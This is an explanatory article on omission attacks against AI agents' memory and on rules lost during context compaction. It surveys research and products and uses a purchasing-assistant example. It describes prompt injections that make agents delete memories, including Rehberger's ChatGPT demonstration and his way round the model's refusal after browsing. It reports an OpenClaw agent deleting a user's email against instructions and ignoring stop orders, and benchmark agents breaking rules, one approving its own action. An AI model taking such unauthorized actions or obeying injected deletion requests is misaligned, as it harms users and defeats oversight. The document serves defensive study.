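# Omission attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents, and how to detect missing records

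## How an agent stores memories and how one can go missing

In an omission attack on an AI agent's memory, an attacker deliberately removes a legitimate record or keeps it from reaching the agent when the agent needs it. The attacker adds nothing false to the memory. The agent keeps working without that record and may take a harmful action that the record would have prevented.

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by browsing a website, running code, sending a message or making a payment. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., 2025) lists the usual parts besides the model as a planning module, a set of tools and a memory bank. The agent needs the memory bank because the model retains nothing between sessions except what it learned in training. Information about the current task must be in the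 model's context window, the text it can read at one time, which has a maximum length and is cleared when the session ends. An agent that orders supplies for a company over many months therefore keeps records in a memory bank, a set of files or a database that persists between sessions.

One example of agent memory is Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which developers can use when they build on its Claude models. Claude gets a directory of files and can ask to view, create, edit, rename or delete them, while the developer's application stores the files and carries out each request. Claude is automatically instructed to look through the directory before doing anything else, and to assume that it may lose its context window at any moment, including anything it has not written down. Other agents use databases. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026)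 lists several common kinds, including vector databases, which sort texts by similarity of meaning.

### The path of a record

An agent stores a record when a user dictates it or when a model extracts it from a conversation. In the memory system Mem0, for instance, a language model chooses whether to add, update, or delete a record or do nothing, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The record then stays in the store, sometimes for months.

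An agent retrieves memories by searching its stored records and putting a few of them, usually the *k* best matches to the current request, into the context window. In the agents that Dong and colleagues attacked, the model receives the sequence (q₁, R₁), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q, where each qᵢ is one of the *k* most similar past requests, Rᵢ is the reasoning that answered it, and q is the new request. A record ranked *k* + 1 therefore has no influence on the answer.

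When the context window fills up during a long session, the software makes room through compaction, which replaces older parts of the session with a shorter summary or drops them. Anthropic's version summarizes the whole conversation as it nears the limit, and a related feature, context editing, clears out old tool results. The company recommends using compaction together with the memory store, so that the store keeps any information that must survive the summary. Finally, a memory can be deleted at a user's request, by an expiry rule, or by the agent as it tidies its files.

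### A purchasing assistant with six records

Take a purchasing assistant at a small engineering firm. It reads invoices that arrive by email and pays them from the firm's account. Its memory store holds six records, numbered here only for reference:

1. Workshop supplies have a budget of €15,000 a quarter.
2. Deliveries go to the rear entrance, before noon.
3. Pay undisputed invoices within 30 days.
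4. Do not pay Halden Tools until a colleague has confirmed the invoice by phone, using the number in the contract.
5. Halden Tools supplies drill bits and cutting fluid; a usual order costs about €4,000.
6. Send the owner a list of payments every Friday.

Record 4 is a standing rule, an instruction that applies to all later actions. The owner dictated it after a fraudster sent the firm an invoice in Halden's name. Now an invoice for €4,150 arrives, apparently from Halden, with a new bank account number. If record 4 is in its context window, the assistant asks a colleague to phone Halden, whose bookkeeper knows nothing of a new account, and the assistant doesn't pay. Without the record, it sees a familiar supplier, an ordinary amount and a rule about prompt payment, so it pays. The payment then looks unremarkable in the list the owner gets on Friday.

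### Where record 4 can disappear

An attacker who can write a document that the agent reads doesn't need any of the firm's passwords. They can hide instructions in an invoice or a web page, and if the agent follows them, the result is a prompt injection. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, a study of agents that run on a user's own computer, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has no access to the machine but uses hidden text to make the agent act with the agent's own permissions. Karamchandani and colleagues add three other possible attackers: a compromised plugin or tool with permission to write to memory, another user of a shared store, and an insider with access to the database. They consider attackers who plant forged entries, but permission to add entries does not always include permission to delete them. The access needed to cause an omission therefore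 depends on where along the path it happens.

**The record is never written** to the store, even though the owner stated the rule. *MemFail* (2026), a benchmark of memory failures, includes a case with no attacker, in which a system refuses to store "Dan likes burgers" because it wrongly sees a contradiction with "Dan likes pizza". *HaluMem* (2025) measures a closely related fault, dividing the number of updates a system missed by the number it should have made. To cause such a gap on purpose, an attacker has to influence the decision to write or the act of writing. The agents in Dong and colleagues' study use feedback from users to decide which records to keep, so a user who marked good results as bad could presumably keep true records out. A compromised tool could cause a gap more easily, because Claude learns whether a write succeeded only from the text that the developer's application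 sends back. An application under an attacker's control could report success and save nothing.

An attacker can delete a memory. In Anthropic's tool, a single command removes a file or a whole directory, and an edit with no replacement text cuts a passage out of a file. An insider or a compromised tool can do this directly, while the author of a document would have to do it through the agent. When Chen and colleagues made an agent's memory file read-only, Linux blocked attempts to overwrite, append to or truncate it, but the agent could still delete it, because permission to delete a file comes from the folder that contains it. Three stronger controls blocked every operation they tried, including deletion, but also blocked updates that the operator had approved. Chen and colleagues also describe a variant they call denial, in which a change of permissions leaves the file in place but unreadable.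 An agent whose loading code tolerates errors may then carry on as if the file had never existed.

**A record can be overwritten or merged.** *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) lists overwriting correct memories and inserting false ones as ways to manipulate an agent. Merging does similar damage by accident. *MemDoctor* (2026) uses the term "update loss" for cases where a system adds new information to an existing record and loses some of what the record held. To simulate this, the researchers instruct a model to remove everything from a merged record that would answer a given question, while keeping the text fluent and leaving no sign of a cut. Records 4 and 5, for example, might merge into a note that covers what Halden sells and what it charges but omits the rule. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) measures a related error, in which a system files two separate facts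 under one key and hides the current value of one. At a false-merge rate of 5%, 6.1% of queries lost their current value; at 20%, 22.5% did. Merging is more worrying than its accidental nature suggests, because someone who is only allowed to add information about Halden could still trigger a merge that removes the rule.

Records can go missing when an administrator, or the agent itself, **rolls back** the store to an older copy. *ChronoMem* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts an undo request in ordinary language and returns the memory to an earlier snapshot, after which the agent has to behave as if later records did not exist. If the owner dictated the rule in record 4 on Tuesday and the store is returned to Monday's copy, the rule disappears even though no command mentioned it. An insider could order such a restore, and an attacker could perhaps trigger one with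 a hidden instruction worded as an undo request. Defenders can also lose records while repairing an attack. Chen and colleagues restored corrupted files from protected backups and succeeded in all eight attacks they tested this way, but restoring a snapshot also discards legitimate updates made since it was taken. An attacker could therefore damage an unimportant file so that the repair deletes the record they want removed.

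**Not retrieved.** The record is intact in the store, but the search doesn't return it. *MemTrace* (2026), which traces the errors of memory systems to their causes, describes a store that recorded that a man named Calvin had recently bought a Ferrari. When asked a question that depended on this fact, the system retrieved only vague memories about vehicles and about Calvin. If the purchasing assistant retrieves two records and record 4 ranks third, the result for the firm is the same as if record 4 had been deleted. Anyone who can add records to a shared store can try to influence that ranking. In a file-based store, adding a full stop to the start of a file's name would hide the file, and any rule in it, from the directory listing that Anthropic recommends.

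**Compaction can drop the rule.** A summary may leave the rule out or weaken it; *MemFail* gives the example of "deathly allergic to peanuts" becoming "allergic to peanuts". In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that condensing records can remove the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while the summary still scores well on general recall tests. If the owner gave the instruction in the middle of a session and the agent never saved it, it can survive only in the summary. An attacker without access to the memory store could trigger compaction with a document long enough to fill the context window, but would not control what the summary keeps.

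### Omission and injection

Most published attacks on agent memory are injection attacks, which add false or hostile content rather than remove records. (Prompt injection is different. It gets an agent to follow hidden instructions, which may order an addition or a deletion.) In MINJA, a standard example by Dong and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory bank. The attacker asks questions phrased so that the agent itself writes and stores misleading reasoning, for example that one patient's data is now under another patient's number. When the victim later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records and follows them. Across three agents, the attacker got the malicious records into memory 98.2% of the time on average, and the records produced the intended wrong reasoning in 76.8% of attempts.

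Karamchandani and colleagues describe an attack closer to the purchasing example. It plants records asserting that someone has already completed a safety check, so that the agent skips it. An attacker could target the purchasing assistant by adding a seventh record that reads "Halden Tools: phone confirmation completed by accounts." The firm would lose the same money as if record 4 had been removed, but the seventh record would stay in the store, where an inspector could read it, ask who wrote it and compare it with the phone log. Software can examine it too. The defence proposed in the same work scores each suspicious entry on five signs of forgery. It cut the attack's success rate to as low as 0%, with no false alarms on 326 genuine traces.

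Such filters cannot score a missing entry. An inspector who opens the store after an omission finds five records, all of them true. To learn that there used to be six, the inspector needs evidence from outside the store, such as a backup, a person who remembers dictating the rule, or a log that the attacker could not alter. Serial numbers inside the store would expose a careless attacker by leaving a gap, such as a jump from 3 to 5, but anyone who can rewrite the store can renumber it. Hash chains address this weakness. They are logs in which each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it.

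### Attack, accident and authorized deletion

An accident can also leave five records, as can the owner deleting the rule because the phone check has become a nuisance. Some legitimate cleanup is especially likely to remove rules like this one. Anthropic advises developers to periodically delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time, and a warning about one supplier may go unread until that supplier next sends an invoice.

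Deleting a memory for privacy can remove more than the person intended. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that users of current assistants cannot remove a particular prompt without removing the whole conversation around it. If the owner mentioned a home address and the Halden rule in the same conversation, erasing the address also erases the rule's source. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, address the opposite problem, in which copies survive a deletion. They encrypt each memory with a key that depends on the keys of the memories it came from, so forgetting one source makes everything derived from it unreadable. When the model summarized whole sessions and also read its earlier summaries, forgetting 1% of the conversational turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories. Lin and colleagues report only 3.8% for the same system when the model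 worked from four turns at a time. The lost memories can be derived again from the surviving material with one model call for each affected session or window, but someone has to know that this is needed.

A record of who deleted what can help determine whether a deletion was an attack, but it is not enough on its own. Chen and colleagues traced 21 malicious changes to agents' files and 21 matching harmless runs, and in all 42 cases they could identify both the file and the agent process that wrote to it. The malicious and harmless changes looked alike because the agent had made all of them itself, with permissions it legitimately held. Whether a deletion was an attack depends on who wanted it and whether that person had the authority to ask for it, and an operating system does not ordinarily record either.

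### What researchers have studied

Lin and colleagues divide a memory's life into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and rollback. An attacker could remove records in several of these phases, but all six entries in their table of representative write-phase attacks involve adding something, such as a poisoned document, a misleading web page or an imitation of a successful past task. The central risk they name for forgetting is incomplete removal, where information that should be gone survives in a summary or an index. That risk matters to someone who has asked a company to erase personal data, but the firm with the purchasing assistant is missing information that it should still have.

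The survey by Lin and colleagues does cover loss, since one of its four security objectives is availability, which includes access to legitimate memory. Lin and colleagues also propose governance conditions for memory systems. But the five entries marked for availability in their table of evidence concern repair, access rules, rollback and erasure, and none is an attack that works by removing a record. Their most relevant point is that rules that keep records according to how often or how recently the agent used them may preserve hostile entries while discarding legitimate ones. An attacker who writes a record designed to match many requests also makes it look useful, whereas record 4 matches hardly any.

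Ding and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they coded 435 works by the stages of memory they touch. Retrieval appears in 269 works and writing in 200, while forgetting appears in 66 and rollback in 27. The gap is wide, although the proportions are rough because the corpus is a selection and Ding and colleagues did the coding themselves.

The clearest exception is the catalogue of attacks by Chen and colleagues, which includes deletion and denial as well as modification and addition, though those first two account for only 5 of its 23 categories. In their experiments, 35 attacks began with the agent reading hostile content and ended with a lasting change to its files. In the other 20, the researchers changed file names, locations and permissions directly, using the agent's account. These 20 attacks tested how well an operating system copes with such changes, but did not test whether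 a hidden instruction could get an agent to delete one of its own memories.

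## Deletion through the memory tool: the 2024 ChatGPT demonstration

An attacker can delete an agent's memories without access to its memory store if hidden text can make the agent call its own delete command. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this on OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2024 and described it in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red.

### The demonstration

ChatGPT had recently gained a memory feature. The model saved facts by calling a tool, and the software placed them in the context window of later chats. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, that users could tell ChatGPT to forget something. The model therefore had to judge whether the user wanted a memory deleted, based on the text in its context window, which could include a document from a stranger.

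Rehberger tried three ways of delivering hostile text to ChatGPT. When the user referred to a Google document in a chat, ChatGPT followed the instructions in the document, saved each bullet point as a memory and used the memories in a new chat. An uploaded image also worked. Web pages were harder because ChatGPT at first would not call the memory tool after browsing. Rehberger got around this a few times, using pages that either told ChatGPT to call another tool first or delayed the instruction until a later turn of the conversation. He concluded that no software rule was blocking the tool and that the protection probably depended on a language model's judgement.

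Rehberger's account covers deletion in one sentence and a screenshot. He reports that a simple injected instruction could delete all existing memories, but he doesn't say how many times he tried it or how often it worked. He also doesn't report trying to delete one chosen memory and leave the rest, which is what an attacker would want from the purchasing assistant. An owner would notice an empty memory store, but probably wouldn't notice one missing record if five sensible ones remained.

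When ChatGPT used the memory tool, the words "Memory updated" appeared above its reply, and the user could click on them to see the change. Rehberger told users to watch for this notice and to check what ChatGPT had "remembered or deleted". The notice did not show whether a memory had been added or deleted, so users had to click to find out. An agent that processes invoices overnight has nobody watching for such a notice. A deletion is also harder to recover from than a planted memory. In *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, a follow-up post on the same blog, Rehberger planted a memory that made ChatGPT answer every question with a maintenance message. The victim could fix this by finding and removing the odd entry, but a victim of deletion has to get the lost text from somewhere else.

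### Safety issue or security vulnerability?

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger wrote that he would have liked to know why. There is a case for OpenAI's label, since the attacker bypassed no password or access control and the tool carried out the model's request as designed. On this view, the fault lay in whose instructions the model followed, and developers usually address that kind of fault through training.

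Rehberger argued on Embrace The Red that the flaw had nothing to do with model safety, because it let outsiders add to or erase a user's stored data and so affect every later conversation. His experience with web pages supports this view. He overcame the model's caution by changing tactics, whereas software that disabled the memory tool after browsing would have stopped the attack however the request was phrased.

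OpenAI did act on a related attack later that year, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT send the user's conversations to an outside server. It closed the route to the server, but Futurism quoted Rehberger as saying that a website or untrusted document could still invoke the memory tool. Like Rehberger, the security company Tenable classed the planting of memories through web content as a vulnerability. Its advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* lists it as medium severity and unpatched at the time.

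ChatGPT's memory has changed since the 2024 demonstration. Users can still ask it to forget a saved memory, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and some plans offer a version history. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. A newer form of memory replaces the list of separate items with a summary that ChatGPT keeps revising. The summary can omit details that ChatGPT still uses, so a fact's absence from it is weak evidence that the fact was deleted.

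### Who can delete what in current products

Anthropic leaves most of the memory tool's safeguards to the developer. It specifies no confirmation, log or undo for Claude's delete requests, and rules out only the deletion of the top folder. If Claude creates a file under a name already in use, the application may return an error or overwrite the old file. For developers whose agents keep untidy notes, Anthropic also suggests a prompt telling Claude that it can delete files that are "no longer relevant". Under that prompt, a forged letter saying that Halden's invoicing problem has been solved would give Claude a reason to delete record 4.

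Anthropic's hosted memory stores offer more protection. *Using agent memory* explains that every change creates an "immutable" version with a note of who made it, and that deleting a memory does not delete its versions. Anthropic keeps each version for 30 days after it is written, and keeps recent versions for longer only while the memory is live. *Delete a Memory* confirms that the 30 days start when the version is written, not when the memory is deleted. Suppose the owner dictated record 4 in March and an attacker has it deleted in November. The guaranteed period for the text ended in April, so once the record is deleted, Anthropic no longer promises to keep its text. The entry for the deletion itself should last another 30 days, which would tell the firm that a record had gone but perhaps not what it said. Developers can avoid this loss by exporting versions regularly. There is no restore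 command, so they have to restore any surviving text by hand.

Mem0 no longer deletes records automatically, but it still deletes them on command. The policy mentioned earlier, which let a language model choose whether to add, update or delete a record, belongs to an older version. The current version only adds facts when it processes a conversation, according to *Platform*, Mem0's migration guide. Mem0 acknowledges that the old deletions sometimes removed information that mattered later. *ER-MIA* (2026), a study of injected memories, cites the old policy as one likely reason attacks damaged Mem0's answers more than those of a rival system, A-mem. Under the new policy, a false statement that the phone check has ended would be stored alongside record 4 instead of replacing it, and which of the two the assistant reads would depend on the search.

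Explicit commands can still remove one memory, up to 1,000 listed memories, or everything belonging to a user or agent. Mem0 notes in *Remove Memories Safely* that a bulk deletion with no filter used to wipe an entire project but now produces an error. Agents can also delete memories through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. One version of the deletion tool, listed as *delete_memory* in the Glama tool directory, includes the instruction to delete a memory "after the user confirms", but its code passes the request to Mem0 without checking for confirmation. The safeguard depends on the model following that instruction, so a prompt injection can bypass it.

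Deleted information does not always disappear. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested whether agents still revealed a fact after a request to forget it. With Mem0 running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an indirect question drew out the supposedly deleted value in almost every attempt. This is bad for privacy, and it may not help the purchasing firm, because the test questions were aimed at the missing fact, while an invoice from Halden would not mention a past rule about phone calls.

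OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, keeps its long-term memory in text files, mainly MEMORY.md, which the agent can change with its normal editing tools. A separate command deletes what the agent learned in chosen sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the command offers a preview but does not ask for confirmation. If an entry draws on several sessions and the user purges one of them, the command deletes the whole entry. Record 4 could disappear this way if the software had merged it with a detail from the fraudster's email and the firm then purged everything from that email.

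OpenClaw also has a defence against injection that can itself cause an omission. When the agent edits MEMORY.md after reading material from the network, the software marks the entire file as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. Later edits by the agent do not clear the mark. A hostile web page that prompts one trivial edit could therefore stop every memory in the file, including record 4, from loading automatically. The file remains on disk, and the agent can still open it if something prompts it to. To find out that the file has been excluded, the owner has to read the warning in the software's log or run a diagnostic command that names the file.

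### Measurements since 2024

No one appears to have published a success rate for induced deletion. Researchers have measured the planting of false memories far more thoroughly. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), at least one variant of the attack succeeded in 75% to 100% of samples across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are a poor guide to deletion because a model might be more or less likely to follow a delete command than a save command, and an attacker who wants to remove a single record has to describe it well enough for the agent to find it.

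Overwriting is the closest thing to deletion that anyone has measured. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models as a back-office assistant that handled supplier payments over 60 simulated sessions. The user stated details such as a supplier's account, and outside documents later contradicted some of them. Every five sessions, the software merged entries on the same topic and kept the newest value. With no defence, these contradictions led to a wrong action in 82% of cases for Llama 4 Maverick, 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 20% to 24% for three other models and 6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The planted texts were simple and fixed, so a more inventive attacker would probably do better. Such attacks combine omission with injection, since a false record replaces the true one.

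The same experiment had a side effect that looks more like an omission. In one version, the software labelled entries as trusted or untrusted, gave a merged entry the lower of the two labels, and let untrusted entries expire after 20 sessions. If a planted note was merged with the user's own statement on the same topic, the user's statement could become untrusted and expire too. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the necessary detail was missing for 12% of requests, compared with 2% when the software kept trusted and untrusted entries apart. The gap was 4 to 10 percentage points across all six models. An attacker might use the same mechanism against record 4 by sending an innocuous note about paying Halden and waiting for the merged record to expire.

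Motwani's results also suggest why an attacker would delete a genuine record. In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. A forged account number is therefore much more likely to be used once the genuine record is gone.

### Three defences applied to record 4

Rehberger recommended that software always ask the user before a dangerous operation "like deleting all memories". Confirming only mass deletions would not protect record 4, because an attacker can delete it without touching the other records. The check would have to cover single deletions, edits and overwrites, since cutting one sentence from a file has the same effect as deleting the record. It should show the full text of the stored rule, preferably to the owner who dictated it, because a colleague who sees only "Delete outdated supplier note?" has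 little reason to refuse.

People also approve requests they should reject. Motwani varied how often a simulated user accepted requests to confirm a planted value. Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 15.3% of the time when the user accepted half of these requests, and never when the user accepted none. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, can send deletions to a human reviewer with a comparison of the memory before and after. An optional feature stops asking about a type of request once the reviewer has made the same decision often enough. After a few weeks of approving routine cleanups, a reviewer might therefore not be asked about a harmful deletion.

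Soft deletion hides a record but keeps its text for a recovery period. The recovery tool in *memorywire* works this way by default. The firm could restore record 4, but the assistant would still lose access to the rule at once and could pay the forged invoice the same afternoon. Soft deletion helps only if someone notices the loss before the recovery period ends, and a patient attacker can wait until then to send the invoice. It would help more to delay the deletion, keeping the rule in force for a week and sending the owner a message that the deletion is pending. A tombstone, a log entry recording the deletion, would let the firm check later whether a record had been deleted.

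If the software blocked deletion once the agent had read untrusted text, an instruction in an invoice could not make the agent delete record 4 in the same session. This would be moderately inconvenient, because the purchasing assistant reads outside email in almost every session and the firm would have to tidy the assistant's memory in separate ones. The block fails if the hostile instruction is saved to memory and takes effect in a later session with no outside text, unless the software also records where the instruction came from. ChatGPT normally does not use its memory feature in chats that connect to outside applications, but SecurityWeek reported in January 2026 that researchers had used a shared file to get around this separation. Neither measure would stop an insider from deleting the record directly.

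The simplest protection for a standing rule may be to deny the agent write access to it. Anthropic's hosted stores let a developer attach a store as read-only, and the file system then rejects the agent's writes regardless of what the agent has read. The firm could keep record 4 there and let the assistant write its everyday notes elsewhere. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* advises users not to rely on memory for enforcement at all, because a note about a required approval does not enforce it. If the payment software blocked any new bank account until a colleague approved it, losing record 4 would matter much less. But somebody has to build that block, which takes more work than dictating record 4 in one sentence.

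## Loss during summarizing: the OpenClaw inbox and the ConstraintRot experiments

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting email anyway. She ordered it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted her posts about the incident.

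Yue blamed compaction. Her instruction had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to summarize the session, and she wrote that the instruction was lost in the process. Nobody was attacking her. This is her own diagnosis, and the posts that Willison quotes don't include the summary that could confirm it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suspects that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all she could find, might have missed something, and hadn't worked that part out. The loss of her first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later orders to stop.

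The extent of the damage is uncertain too. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

### Re-creating the inbox

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with 460 emails and an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The mailbox contained about 157,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the software compacted the session once it passed 100,000. They used OpenClaw's prompt for the summary. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on, without ever approving a deletion. They ran 20 sessions up to compaction and continued each one five times with differently worded prompts, for a total of 100 continuations.

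The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary omitted the instruction to wait, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. These figures rest on only 20 summaries. Fifteen of them omitted the instruction, even though OpenClaw's prompt calls for a section on the user's constraints and preferences.

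Repeating the instruction right after compaction cut the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it deleted email while asking for confirmation. The missing instruction therefore seems to explain more than half of the deletions, but not all. The wording of the summaries may also have contributed, since at least one changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional email and spam.

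### Nine rules and seven models

The inbox experiment tested one instruction with one model. Shiyang Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested more of both with a benchmark called ConstraintRot. (This work is separate from the study of self-hosted agents by Chen, Denis and colleagues.)

Each ConstraintRot session starts with a rule, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. Ordinary tasks follow until the history is long enough to compact. A user then asks for something the rule forbids and supplies all the information needed to do it, so missing information can't explain a refusal. The agent must answer with a single tool call. A program checks that call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field, but the call never runs.

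Five of the nine tasks use what Chen calls soft rules, which forbid actions that would be normal at another company. They ban emailing outsiders, spending more than $100, sending a status report by email, changing databases outside an approved region, and writing in any language but English. The other four tasks use hard rules, which ban destroying a production database, reading a private access key, disclosing a customer's social security number, and switching off audit logs. Models often refuse to do these four things even without a rule against them.

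Chen ran seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three times on each task under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions. No model broke a rule that was still in its context window, but after one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. They took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions that never contained a rule, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

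The models differed widely. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after plain compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of sessions. Those two did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, and Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden request look like routine unfinished work. With 27 sessions per model and condition, some of that difference could be chance. The overall effect is more certain. In a larger run of 1,080 sessions on five of the models, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

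### Did losing the rule cause the violations?

Chen had a separate language model judge whether the rule was still present after compaction. On five models, with plain compaction and two kinds of attack combined, the rule survived in 90 sessions, and the agents never broke it in those sessions. They broke it in 38% of the 315 sessions where it had disappeared. A simple keyword search covering all seven models gave similar violation rates, 1% when the rule survived and 43% when it had disappeared.

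A model that writes careful summaries might also be better at following rules, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. Chen therefore gave GLM-5.1 two versions of the same summary. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and never when the summary included it.

In another experiment, one model wrote the summary and a different model acted on it, with 15 sessions for each pairing. Agents working from GLM's summaries broke the rule in 7% to 13% of sessions, whichever model was acting. Agents working from summaries by DeepSeek or Claude broke it in 33% to 93%. GLM broke the rule in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, so its good record depended largely on how it summarized. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not the agent. That slightly overstates the result, because with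 DeepSeek's summaries Claude broke the rule in 33% of sessions and DeepSeek in 93%. Still, a company that tests an assistant and later switches to a cheaper model for its summaries would need to test it again.

### Deletion or dilution?

A rival explanation is that a rule can stay in the context window but lose its influence as other text accumulates. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this without compaction. The "omission constraints" in the title are prohibitions, unrelated to omission attacks. Twelve models read a file with eight formatting rules, then worked through a long conversation about a faulty web application. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time.

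Gamage attributes the decline to diluted attention, meaning that the model gives less weight to the rule as the conversation grows. He did not measure attention, which commercial models don't expose. A lapse could also encourage later ones, since the model can see its own bulleted answers in the conversation. The evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four models, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, hardly broke any rule. Compliance fell mainly for the bullet-point rule and held up well for most of the other prohibitions.

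Chen found that GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. This rules out dilution for one model at a modest length, but Gamage's conversations ran to about 35,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues offer a better comparison, using histories of about 100,000 tokens and rules such as drafting emails for the user instead of sending them. When gpt-oss-120b was free to reply or call tools, it complied as follows:

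| What the model received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 27.8% |
| Full history, including the rule | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history that included the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule restated after it | 99.7% |

The rule worked less well inside a long history than when restated at the end, which is consistent with dilution, but compaction removed most of the remaining effect. Smaller models gave a different result on a multiple-choice version of the test. Qwen3-30B-A3B complied 45.7% of the time when the full history included the rule and 44.5% when the rule was absent, so the rule had almost no influence even before compaction. With the summary, compliance rose to 59.8%.

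Dilution may therefore be the bigger problem for weaker models in long sessions. Deletion better fits Chen's results and the inbox experiment, in which the agent obeyed the instruction for 100,000 tokens until the software compacted the session. The difference matters when investigating a failure, because a diluted rule is still in the saved context.

### Which rules disappear, and where

After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for soft rules and 6 for hard ones. Models refuse many of the hard requests even when the rule is gone, so the smaller rise doesn't show that summaries preserve hard rules better. Record 4, the purchasing assistant's instruction not to pay Halden Tools without a phone check, is a soft rule, since paying a familiar supplier is the assistant's ordinary work. The most similar task in ConstraintRot is the $100 spending limit, where violations rose by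 43 points.

The effect of compaction also depends on how the rule enters the conversation. Chen tested three models on the five soft tasks with the rule in different places. Compaction caused no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of developer instructions that the software did not summarize. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Record 4 starts as a user's instruction and enters later sessions as a memory entry. Compaction can then remove the assistant's working copy while the original stays in the store, so an inspector would find all six records intact. The assistant could reread the file, but only if something prompted it to.

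Several widely used software packages have the same problem. With the summarizing component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 sessions and GLM in 14 of another 20, although GLM's own summaries had preserved the rule in ConstraintRot. A component of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, keeps only the most recent messages. It dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek broke the rule in all 20 sessions. These samples are small, and DeepSeek was one of the two models that compaction affected most in the main experiment, so the figures may be close to a worst case. One method that kept the oldest turn produced no violations, which was nearly guaranteed because ConstraintRot puts the rule at the start.

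Chen also set a tight word limit for the summaries in the main experiment, so the 30% figure describes quite severe compaction. In a separate test, the rule survived 88% of the time with a 300-word limit, and agents broke it in 7% of sessions. With a 15-word limit, survival fell to 23% and violations rose to 28%.

A longer summary can still lose most of the rules if the history is also much longer. Wang and colleagues mostly got summaries of several hundred tokens from histories of 100,000 tokens, and the methods they tested kept only 17% of the rules on average. Rules stated near the end of the history were usually kept more often than rules stated at the beginning. In their tests on histories of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the prompt and the type of conversation.

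### Repeated compaction and stronger models

A long session may go through compaction many times, and each new summary builds on the last. Once a summary drops a rule, the next has nothing to restore it from. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations reached 78% after four rounds.

In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) tracked whether the text of the rules survived compression. They took the configurations of 20 agents from public code repositories and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress them using the prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. One round preserved 53% of the safety rules, and five rounds preserved 10%. The drop is less surprising given that each round halved the text, leaving about 3% of the original length after five. An agent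 whose software reloads its configuration file after every compaction would not lose its rules this way.

Missing text also doesn't always lead to a wrong action. When Zerhoudi and colleagues tested 200 medical scenarios, Sonnet's summaries preserved the relevant safety information in 81% of them. The agent still passed 92.5% of the scenarios, compared with 96.5% when it had the full policy.

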